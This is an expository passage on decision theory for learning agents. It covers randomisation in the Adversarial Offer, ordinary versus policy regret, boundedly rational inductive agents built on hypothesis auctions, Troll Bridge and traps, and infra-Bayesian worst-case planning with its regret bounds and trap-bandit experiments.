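Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer concede that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently. An adversary would need an agent's source code, the exact state of its machine, and any noisy input, such as a video stream, to predict it. They object in principle to relying on this, because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problem, and it seems odd for it to depend on unpredictable coins being easy to get. This objection is unlikely to worry a designer whose agent has a good random-number generator.

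A more practical objection is that the environment may punish using a coin. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes the original Adversarial Offer. A buyer can buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The chosen box therefore contains money only 25% of the time, and buying loses 25 cents on average. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, still favours buying. At most one box is empty, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3, which makes it seem worth at least $1.50.

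The seller doesn't need to be a good predictor. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. At least one box then seems worth $1.05 or more, but the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average.

If the buyer chooses a box by tossing a fair coin that the seller can't predict, and she fills one box, he gains 50 cents on average in the $3 version. But she may be able to predict that he will use a coin. She can then leave both boxes empty, and he loses the full dollar. A defender of randomising could reply that the buyer should be able to hide that he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that one might then also declare all problems like Newcomb's impossible. Whether a coin helps therefore depends on what the environment can predict about it ("Checking whether the environment penalises exploration itself").

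There is also a general Bayesian argument that randomising is never necessary. As Icard (2019) explains in *Why Be Random?*, the expected utility of a mixed choice is an average of the expected utilities of the actions in the mix, so it can't exceed the highest of them. But the argument assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. This assumption fails in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, where a mix with q = 3/4 earns more than either option alone.

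### When lower regret means lower reward

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer object to regret for another reason, which applies even if the agent has a perfect coin. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the agent takes the first option with probability p, that option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more.

| p | First option | Second option | Agent's average reward | Regret |
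|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Regret is p²/4, so the agent minimises it by never taking the first option, but this also minimises its reward. As p falls from 1 to 0, the agent's reward drops by 0.5, and its regret falls only because the value of the second option drops by more, 0.75.

A two-boxer could answer that the second option is better at every p above zero, and that this should count towards regret. Another of their examples avoids that dispute by removing the extra p/4. Both options then always give equal rewards, so every policy has zero regret, yet rewards still range from 0.25 to 0.75. Even a committed two-boxer has no reason to prefer the lower reward here, but ordinary regret doesn't distinguish it from the higher one.

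The best defence of regret is to change the comparison. Arora and colleagues, who introduced policy regret, made much the same criticism in bandit theory. If an agent keeps repeating an action that makes every action earn the worst possible reward in the next round, it has almost no ordinary regret, because it has made all the alternatives equally bad. Policy regret removes this problem. In the Newcomb example, always taking the first option has a policy regret of zero, and always taking the second has 0.5 per round. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent that always takes the sure 1/2 has no policy regret against either fixed option, and 0.0625 per round against the best mix.

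So the objection is convincing against ordinary regret but not against regret in general. Policy regret bounds also give rates, which the proposed alternative lacks. Morrill (2022) defends regret more broadly, as the basis of a "hindsight rationality" that rests on the learner's own experience and requires resilience to uncertainty, change and adversaries.

However, no algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear in every environment that responds to past actions. Policy regret also requires a definite answer to what another policy would have earned, and an agent that has followed only one policy may have no way to find that out.

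### Holding hypotheses to their promises

The alternative uses only the rewards that the agent receives. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) faces a finite set of options in each round. It picks one and estimates that option's reward as a number between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that also selects an option and gives an estimate of its reward. The designer chooses the class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit.

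Let e_t be the agent's estimate in round t, r_t its reward, and h_t the reward that a hypothesis promises. The agent rejects the hypothesis in round t if h_t is greater than e_t. It can test the hypothesis only in rounds in which it takes the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum of r_t − h_t over its tests so far. A BRIA has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** For every ε > 0, the average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds is at most ε once T is large enough.
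- **Coverage.** For every hypothesis in the class, either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or the record, looked at in the rounds in which the agent rejects it, goes to minus infinity.

The first condition alone rules out almost no behavior, because an agent that always estimates 0 meets it whatever it does. Coverage requires the agent to raise its estimates to match any promise that holds up, and the first condition then requires it to earn enough to justify those estimates.

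The Simplified Adversarial Offer shows how the conditions work together:

1. Take the hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 1/2. Every test pays exactly 1/2, so its record stays at 0.
2. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least 1/2.
3. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward in the limit is at least 1/2.
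4. The second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the first option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

This agent meets the standard without a coin, although its ordinary regret is linear. But if the class includes the hypothesis that the second option yields a reward of 1, an agent must keep testing that hypothesis forever to meet the standard, losing 1/2 each time, though less and less often.

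### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that such agents exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account in an imaginary currency, which starts at zero. In each round:

1. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all the money it has if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the bid as its own estimate.
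3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. In their example, the i-th hypothesis on the list gets 1/(t·i²) in round t.

A hypothesis that overestimates loses money, which it needs to win. Since no hypothesis can lose more than it has, the agent's total overestimation is at most the sum of all allowances, which is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 a round. But the allowances of each hypothesis still add up without limit. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have lost all that money in tests, so its record in those tests goes to minus infinity.

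Suppose the agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer, and the first two hypotheses on its list are "the first option gives a reward of 1/2" and "the second option gives a reward of 1", in that order. The second hypothesis can win only after it has accumulated more than 1/2, and it loses the full amount in a single test. With no other hypotheses on the list, it wins about 7 of the first million rounds, and the agent loses about 3.5 in reward.

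The same schedule makes the agent very slow to find a good hypothesis further down the list. If the tenth hypothesis has to save 1/2 before it can outbid a reliable rival, it must wait about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. With allowances of 1/(√t·i²), which also satisfy the theorem's conditions, it waits only about 660 rounds, but the agent then tests the bad hypothesis in the adversarial offer about 1,000 times in a million rounds instead of 7. Oesterheld describes this trade-off to Filan. The criterion leaves the choice of schedule to the designer and gives no guarantee for any particular number of rounds.

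The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses, but the agent can't belong to the class of hypotheses that the auction covers. If the agent did, the class would also contain a hypothesis that always recommends an option the agent won't take and promises a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

### Guarantees for payoffs and games

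The argument for the sure 1/2 works for any sure payoff. Suppose that in every round the agent can compute a number L_t and efficiently identify an option that pays at least L_t whenever the agent takes it. Then, in the limit, its average reward is at least the average of L_t. A BRIA therefore learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem. It also learns not to lose money to the seller of boxes, because it can always keep its dollar.

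Suppose the rewards from some option are independent random draws whose means the agent can compute efficiently. Then, with probability 1, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of those means. The proof uses hypotheses that predict rewards slightly below the mean. The record of such a hypothesis rises over many tests, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

A similar result covers numbers that are fixed but too hard to predict. For example, the reward for one option might be a binary digit far into π, and the reward for the other a known amount x. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when x is below 1/2 and x when x is above 1/2.

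The result for games is much less specific. In the limit, each BRIA averages at least the payoff it can guarantee itself by sticking to its best fixed action. For any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than their guaranteed payoffs, some pair of BRIAs converges to play arbitrarily close to that mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from "Checking whether rewards depend on past actions", the guaranteed payoff is 1, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate and earn about 3 each, whereas low-regret learners converge to mutual defection.

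The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Oesterheld tells Filan that exact copies would learn to cooperate, because when a hypothesis that recommends defection wins in one agent, it also wins in the other, so both defect and get 1. If hypotheses can make the two agents' choices independent, for example by randomising, cooperation breaks down. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

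### When the environment punishes tests

The proof that BRIAs can cooperate depends on each agent punishing the other's tests. Whenever one agent tests a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's current estimate, the other plays the most damaging response. The tested hypothesis builds up a very poor record, and the agent may then reject it, even if following its advice would have earned a high reward in other rounds.

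A troll can exploit this too. At Troll Bridge, suppose the first two hypotheses on the list promise 0.5 for staying and 1 for crossing. The auction has no designated exploration steps, so the original troll does not destroy the bridge. The crossing hypothesis wins the auction once it has saved slightly more than 0.5. It then earns 1, its wealth grows, and the agent crosses from then on.

Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the winning hypothesis has bid less than it promised because it was short of money. The crossing hypothesis always wins before it has saved 1, so every crossing fails and the hypothesis loses all its money each time. The agent earns about 0.5 a round and meets the standard, although an agent that always crossed would earn 1. The guarantee for sure payoffs doesn't help, because crossing doesn't earn this agent 1 every time.

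Endless testing is dangerous if a test can lead into a trap. Suppose each test of the bad hypothesis in the adversarial offer also had a 1% chance of ending all future reward. With the slow allowances, the agent makes about 7 tests in a million rounds and has a 93% chance of avoiding the trap, but with the faster ones it makes about 1,000 tests and its chance falls to 0.004%. If play never ends, it falls into the trap with probability 1 on either schedule. It still counts as a BRIA there, because it lowers its estimates towards 0 and every hypothesis that promises more fails its tests. Asymptotically optimal agents can satisfy their definition in hell for much the same reason.

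Oesterheld acknowledges in the interview that if one hypothesis gives disastrous advice, the agent will occasionally follow it. A logical inductor can try out an unproven trader by giving it a tiny amount to bet, which hardly affects the prices. An agent can't test advice about what to do on such a small scale, because it has to follow the advice to see the result. The designer can keep dangerous options out of the agent's choices, or leave out the hypotheses that recommend them, but must first know which options are dangerous.

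### Learning only what is best now

The theory is also deliberately limited to immediate rewards, so a BRIA learns to choose whichever option gives the highest reward in the present round. By this standard, the agent should take the blue box in Oesterheld's example, which gives a high reward today but lowers rewards for the next thousand rounds.

Against tit-for-tat, this leads to the same poor result as minimising ordinary regret. A very simple hypothesis can use the agent's previous move to promise exactly the reward that defecting will bring. The guarantee for sure payoffs then requires the agent's average reward to be at least the average of those promises. Cooperating always brings less reward than defecting would have brought in the same round, so the agent can meet this requirement only by defecting in almost every round.

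The designer can avoid this by treating a long stretch of play as a single decision. If each option is a strategy played for 100 rounds against a new opponent, the agent learns to cooperate, but each test of a bad strategy also lasts 100 rounds.

For one unbroken run, Oesterheld suggests giving the winner of each auction the discounted rewards that follow, as they arrive. He thinks this would probably work, but he hasn't analysed it in detail. A hypothesis with a good plan for the next hundred rounds would have to promise less at the start, because a worse hypothesis might win an auction halfway through and ruin the plan. Promising less makes it less likely to win the first auction.

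## Planning for the worst case over a set of environments

An agent that can't model its environment exactly may still know something about it, and can aim for the reward that this knowledge guarantees. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Kosoy and Appel have developed since 2020, takes this approach. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy whose worst expected reward over the set is highest. Kosoy and Appel have proved sublinear regret for some such agents, but against a less demanding benchmark than the one used in ordinary regret.

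### Uncertainty without probabilities

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates the approach with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a $100 bet on red as highly as one on black, but they value both bets less when the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability p of red can explain this, because the two bets would be worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars, which add up to $100 for either urn.

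Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty over a set of possibilities to which the agent assigns no probabilities. If someone thinks the second urn could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, and judges each bet by its worst expected value, they value each bet on that urn at $40 and each bet on the first urn at $50.

### The guaranteed value as the comparison

A hypothesis M gives, for each action a, a set M(a) of possible outcome distributions. It is true if the actual distribution is always in that set, whatever has happened before. Within the set, the distribution may change from round to round and respond to the agent's past actions. The regret relative to a true hypothesis M is

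R(T) = T · max_a min_{P ∈ M(a)} E_P[r] − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

The first term is the most that an agent knowing only M could guarantee itself over T rounds. A regret bound has to hold in every environment for which M is true.

Kosoy gives an example with traffic lights. People in one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. An algorithm sets the lights at the two intersections each day. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves, so an exact model would have to include the residents' decisions. A hypothesis in Kosoy's model specifies only the expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road, and allows any split.

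Suppose these numbers are 2,000 and 1,000, and each set of lights has a 60-second cycle. A driver facing a light that is red for r seconds of each cycle waits r²/120 seconds on average. If all the lights are red for 30 seconds, the leisure drivers wait 7.5 seconds each and the others, who pass both intersections, wait 15. The total is 30,000 seconds for every split, and no other setting has a better worst case. On a day when everyone goes to the beach, a setting chosen with hindsight could reduce the total to about 21,000 seconds, even if every light had to stay red for between 10 and 50 seconds. Regret relative to the hypothesis does not include this difference.

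Planning over a set of environments lets a simple hypothesis cover an environment that is too complex to model. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy (writing as Diffractor and Vanessa) point out that an environment more complex than the agent may still have simple properties, such as every other bit of a sequence being 0. The agent's list of hypotheses only has to contain a true statement about the environment, whereas ordinary Bayesian guarantees usually require it to contain the exact environment.

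Several hypotheses can be true at once. If "A pays at least 30 cents on average" and "A pays at least 50 cents on average" are both true, an agent with low regret relative to every hypothesis on its list must earn about 50 cents a round or more. The agent can therefore benefit from a friendly environment, but only if a hypothesis on its list describes the friendliness.

### Optimism about hypotheses, pessimism within them

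Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, extends the upper-confidence-bound idea to such hypotheses:

1. Keep the set of hypotheses that the observations have not ruled out.
2. Find the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value, and the action that achieves it.
3. Repeat that action until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow the set substantially.
4. Discard the hypotheses that don't fit the average outcome, and go back to step 2.

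The chosen hypothesis guarantees at least as much reward as any true hypothesis still in the set, so the agent has almost no regret if the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis. If they don't, the agent learns something, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the set becomes very small.

Kosoy proves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, which may be infinite. The hypotheses must form a family with d parameters, and each must fix certain expected values by linear equations, as in the traffic example. The agent also has to observe outcomes, such as the number of cars on each road, because the reward alone is usually not enough to determine which equations hold.

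Hypotheses that only limit an expected value can be much harder to learn. For one family of such hypotheses, Kosoy proves that regret must grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the action space. With D = 21 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this is about 250,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, ignoring constants.

If the hypotheses are separated by a gap g, regret grows only with log T. This applies to some repeated zero-sum games in which the agent doesn't know the payoffs, where EXP3, the standard adversarial algorithm, has regret of order √T. But Kosoy's logarithmic bound also contains the number of possible pairs of moves raised to the power 17/3, which is about 2,600 when each player has two moves. When g is 0.1, and again leaving out constants and further logarithms, this bound becomes smaller than EXP3's only after about 200 billion rounds.

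### A betting market for imprecise hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a more general method, which combines a simulated betting market with a rule for choosing actions:

1. The market predicts a distribution of outcomes for each action. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and one extra bettor wins when rewards are lower than predicted.
2. The agent chooses its action probabilities by weighing possible regret against what it would learn.
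3. It draws an action, observes the outcome and settles the bets.
4. It sets aside any hypothesis that has been further from the market's predictions than a true hypothesis should be, and goes back to step 1.

The market sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor tends to profit whenever the prediction lies outside the hypothesis's set. The bettor can't end up with more than the total wealth, so these errors must stay small in total. For n hypotheses, the sum of the squared errors is at most ln(2n/δ) with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 12, however many rounds the agent plays.

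The extra bettor prevents a different error, in which the agent keeps expecting too much reward. Suppose an action earns 0.8 on average, and a true hypothesis implies only that it earns at least 0.7. If the market keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor gains nothing. The extra bettor, however, profits until the market lowers its prediction.

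Step 2 relies on a measure called the decision-estimation coefficient. In one version, the agent chooses action probabilities p to achieve

min_p max_M { V(M) − E_p[f(a)] − γ·E_p[D²(a, M)] }

Here V(M) is the value that M guarantees, f(a) is the reward the market predicts for action a, and D(a, M) is the distance from the market's prediction to the nearest distribution in M(a). The number γ sets how much regret the agent accepts in exchange for information. A hypothesis that guarantees far more than the agent expects to earn is a problem only if the agent's actions would not reveal whether the hypothesis is true.

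Appel and Kosoy use a variant of the coefficient that depends on an allowed error ε. They set ε = √(β/T), where β is the limit on the market's total squared error, and their regret bound is 2T times this coefficient plus terms of order √T. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, the whole bound is of order √(βT).

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. In the first two rows, w is the number of equations in each hypothesis. R and σ describe the geometry of the hypotheses. When σ is near 0, outcomes can almost satisfy a hypothesis's equations and still be far from every distribution it allows.

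| Setting | Method | Regret | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear imprecise bandits | IUCB | (R/σ)·d²·w^(5/6)·√T | Each hypothesis fixes expected values |
| Linear imprecise bandits with finitely many actions and outcomes | Betting market | (R/σ)·d·√(wT) | The same |
| MDPs with sets of possible transitions | Betting market | H·√(S³AT) | T episodes of H steps, S states, A actions; expected total reward can be kept to 1 per episode |

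For the MDPs, an earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). After adjusting for the two results' different reward scales, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes with ten states and two actions. Appel and Kosoy's method isn't computationally efficient, and they don't know whether an efficient algorithm can achieve a √T rate.

The weaker comparison makes these results possible for MDPs. In *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues study regret relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight when an adversary may choose a new MDP for each episode. The difficulty then depends on all mixtures of the possible MDPs and can be exponentially greater than for a single fixed MDP. Appel and Kosoy cite a lower bound on this stricter regret that is exponential in the episode length.

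### What happens to traps

These bounds don't protect against traps. In the bandit setting, each action has the same set of possible distributions in every round. In the heaven-and-hell example, either action earns 0 once the agent is in hell, so every true hypothesis must allow a reward of 0 for both. The guaranteed value is then 0, so an agent in hell has no regret, which makes the bound useless even though it holds.

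Tit-for-tat causes a similar problem. The guaranteed value of a single round is 1, so an agent that always defects has no regret relative to it. If each episode instead lasts 100 rounds and the state records the agent's previous move, the guaranteed value rises to about 3 a round, which the agent can earn only by cooperating. But the opponent must then restart in each episode. Appel and Kosoy's result for MDPs assumes such restarts, which also keep a trap from ruining more than one episode.

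### Keeping account of what didn't happen

When making a sequence of decisions, an agent that plans for the worst case can't simply discard the possibilities that an observation rules out. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which the agent says "heads" or "tails" after a fair coin lands, with Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In the first, the agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

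Before the toss, the plan to always say "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while the plan to match the coin has expected rewards of 1 and 0.25. Always saying "tails" therefore has the better worst case. But if the agent sees heads and considers only what can still happen, either word might earn 0, so it has no reason to stick to the plan.

The infra-Bayesian update therefore stores the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With these amounts added, the worst case for saying "tails" is again 0.5, and the worst case for saying "heads" is 0.25.

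### Representing a predictor

The same worst-case rule can represent environments that respond to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, the set contains one environment where the predictor predicted one-boxing and another where it predicted two-boxing. Diffractor and Vanessa add the rule that an agent whose action contradicts the prediction receives an extremely high or infinite reward, which they call Nirvana.

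With the usual payoffs, a one-boxing agent gets $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw this and Nirvana if it didn't, so its worst case is $1,000,000. A two-boxing agent gets $1,000 if the prediction was right and Nirvana if it was wrong, so its worst case is $1,000. Wrong predictions never determine the worst case, and an agent that chooses the action with the better worst case one-boxes.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces Nirvana with missing probability. It works with losses, and a branch in which the agent contradicts the prediction adds no loss. The method also handles a blackmail problem in which a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites and can predict the owner sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there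 are termites and the owner won't. An owner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000. Paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it, but the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

An agent that has such a representation among its hypotheses must learn the best policy to have low regret in the repeated problem. Because it compares whole policies, the agent avoids the difficulty value-based learners have with policies that aren't ratifiable.

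Only some policy-dependent problems fit this framework. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* gives a condition for this called pseudocausality. Roughly, if two policies choose the same actions in every situation that can arise under one of them, the environment must behave the same way under both.

A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes violates this condition. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it there. Suppose the agent would one-box on seeing the million, but the prediction in the environment is wrong. The second box is then empty, so the agent can never contradict the prediction, and it receives at most $1,000. An agent that would two-box on seeing the million can also guarantee itself $1,000, so the worst-case rule does not favor the better policy.

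If the box had a 1% chance of being full regardless of the prediction, the agent would have only a 37% chance of going 100 rounds without contradicting a wrong prediction. Over enough rounds, the best policy would then have the better worst case.

The version with infinite reward works only for deterministic policies, so randomisation needs separate treatment. Diffractor and Vanessa model a random choice as a request to a random-number generator in the environment. Their hypotheses can then specify whether the generator is biased or whether a predictor can read it.

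### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent for problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes. As a check, they gave it only ordinary probabilities in four two-armed bandits, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box contains $1 and the other contains $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, always one-boxing earns 10α on average and always two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy at every accuracy they tested. However, they had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the result shows that the agent can evaluate policies correctly, but not that it could learn the predictor's behaviour for itself.

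In another experiment, each of two arms pays 1 with a probability that can change every round. The probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if, for a million rounds, arm 1 paid 70% of the time and arm 2 only 40%, giving up an average of 0.3 a round. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary might be making arm 1 look attractive.

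The paper compares the agent with Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme case. An agent that wrongly settles on arm 1 could lose up to 0.5 a round. But the paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose arm 2.

### The trap bandit

The most informative experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is the only thing it has to learn. In a risky world, each play of the better-looking arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives the reward more often, but it assigns none to whether the world is safe or risky and always plans for the risky one.

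Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the true world, using the average loss from each choice. Their figures correspond to 100 rounds and a 1% chance of the large loss on each play of the trapped arm. Each play of the trapped arm then adds 9.6 to regret, and each play of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with the large loss |
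|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

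With a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agents mostly keep playing the trapped arm until they suffer the large loss, which has a 63% chance of happening within 100 plays. The infra-Bayesian agent typically plays that arm once, before it knows which arm is which. It has no advantage over a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior, and in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about 100 times as high.

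The difference also appears only when the prior is very wrong. For an agent that knows which arm gives a reward more often, the trapped arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 10q, where q is the probability of a risky world, and the other arm has an expected value of 0.3. A greedy Bayesian agent therefore avoids the trapped arm whenever q is above 4%. Giving the risky world a prior of 10% would provide nearly all the protection without Knightian uncertainty.

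That defence of ordinary priors works less well when the designer can't list the dangers or say how likely they are. But the infra-Bayesian agent also depends on what the designer includes in its set of environments. If the set leaves out the risky world, the agent has no protection against it. If the set allows the large loss on both arms, the agent may have no reason to prefer either.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret remains linear. In the safe world, its regret grows by 0.4 a round for as long as it plays, because it never stops planning for the risky one. This doesn't contradict the √T bounds, which compare the agent's earnings with the value guaranteed across the whole set. With both worlds in the set, that value is only 0.3 a round, and the agent earns it.

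The designer could instead make "safe" and "risky" two separate hypotheses. To achieve low regret relative to each, the agent would then have to find out which is true, which it can do only by playing the arm that may be trapped. An agent that plays this arm until the first large loss and then switches has an expected regret of at most about 960 in a risky world, however long play continues. In a safe world, the cautious agent's regret exceeds that after 2,400 rounds. But if the large loss also ended play, the test itself would be a trap, and keeping both worlds in one set would be safer.
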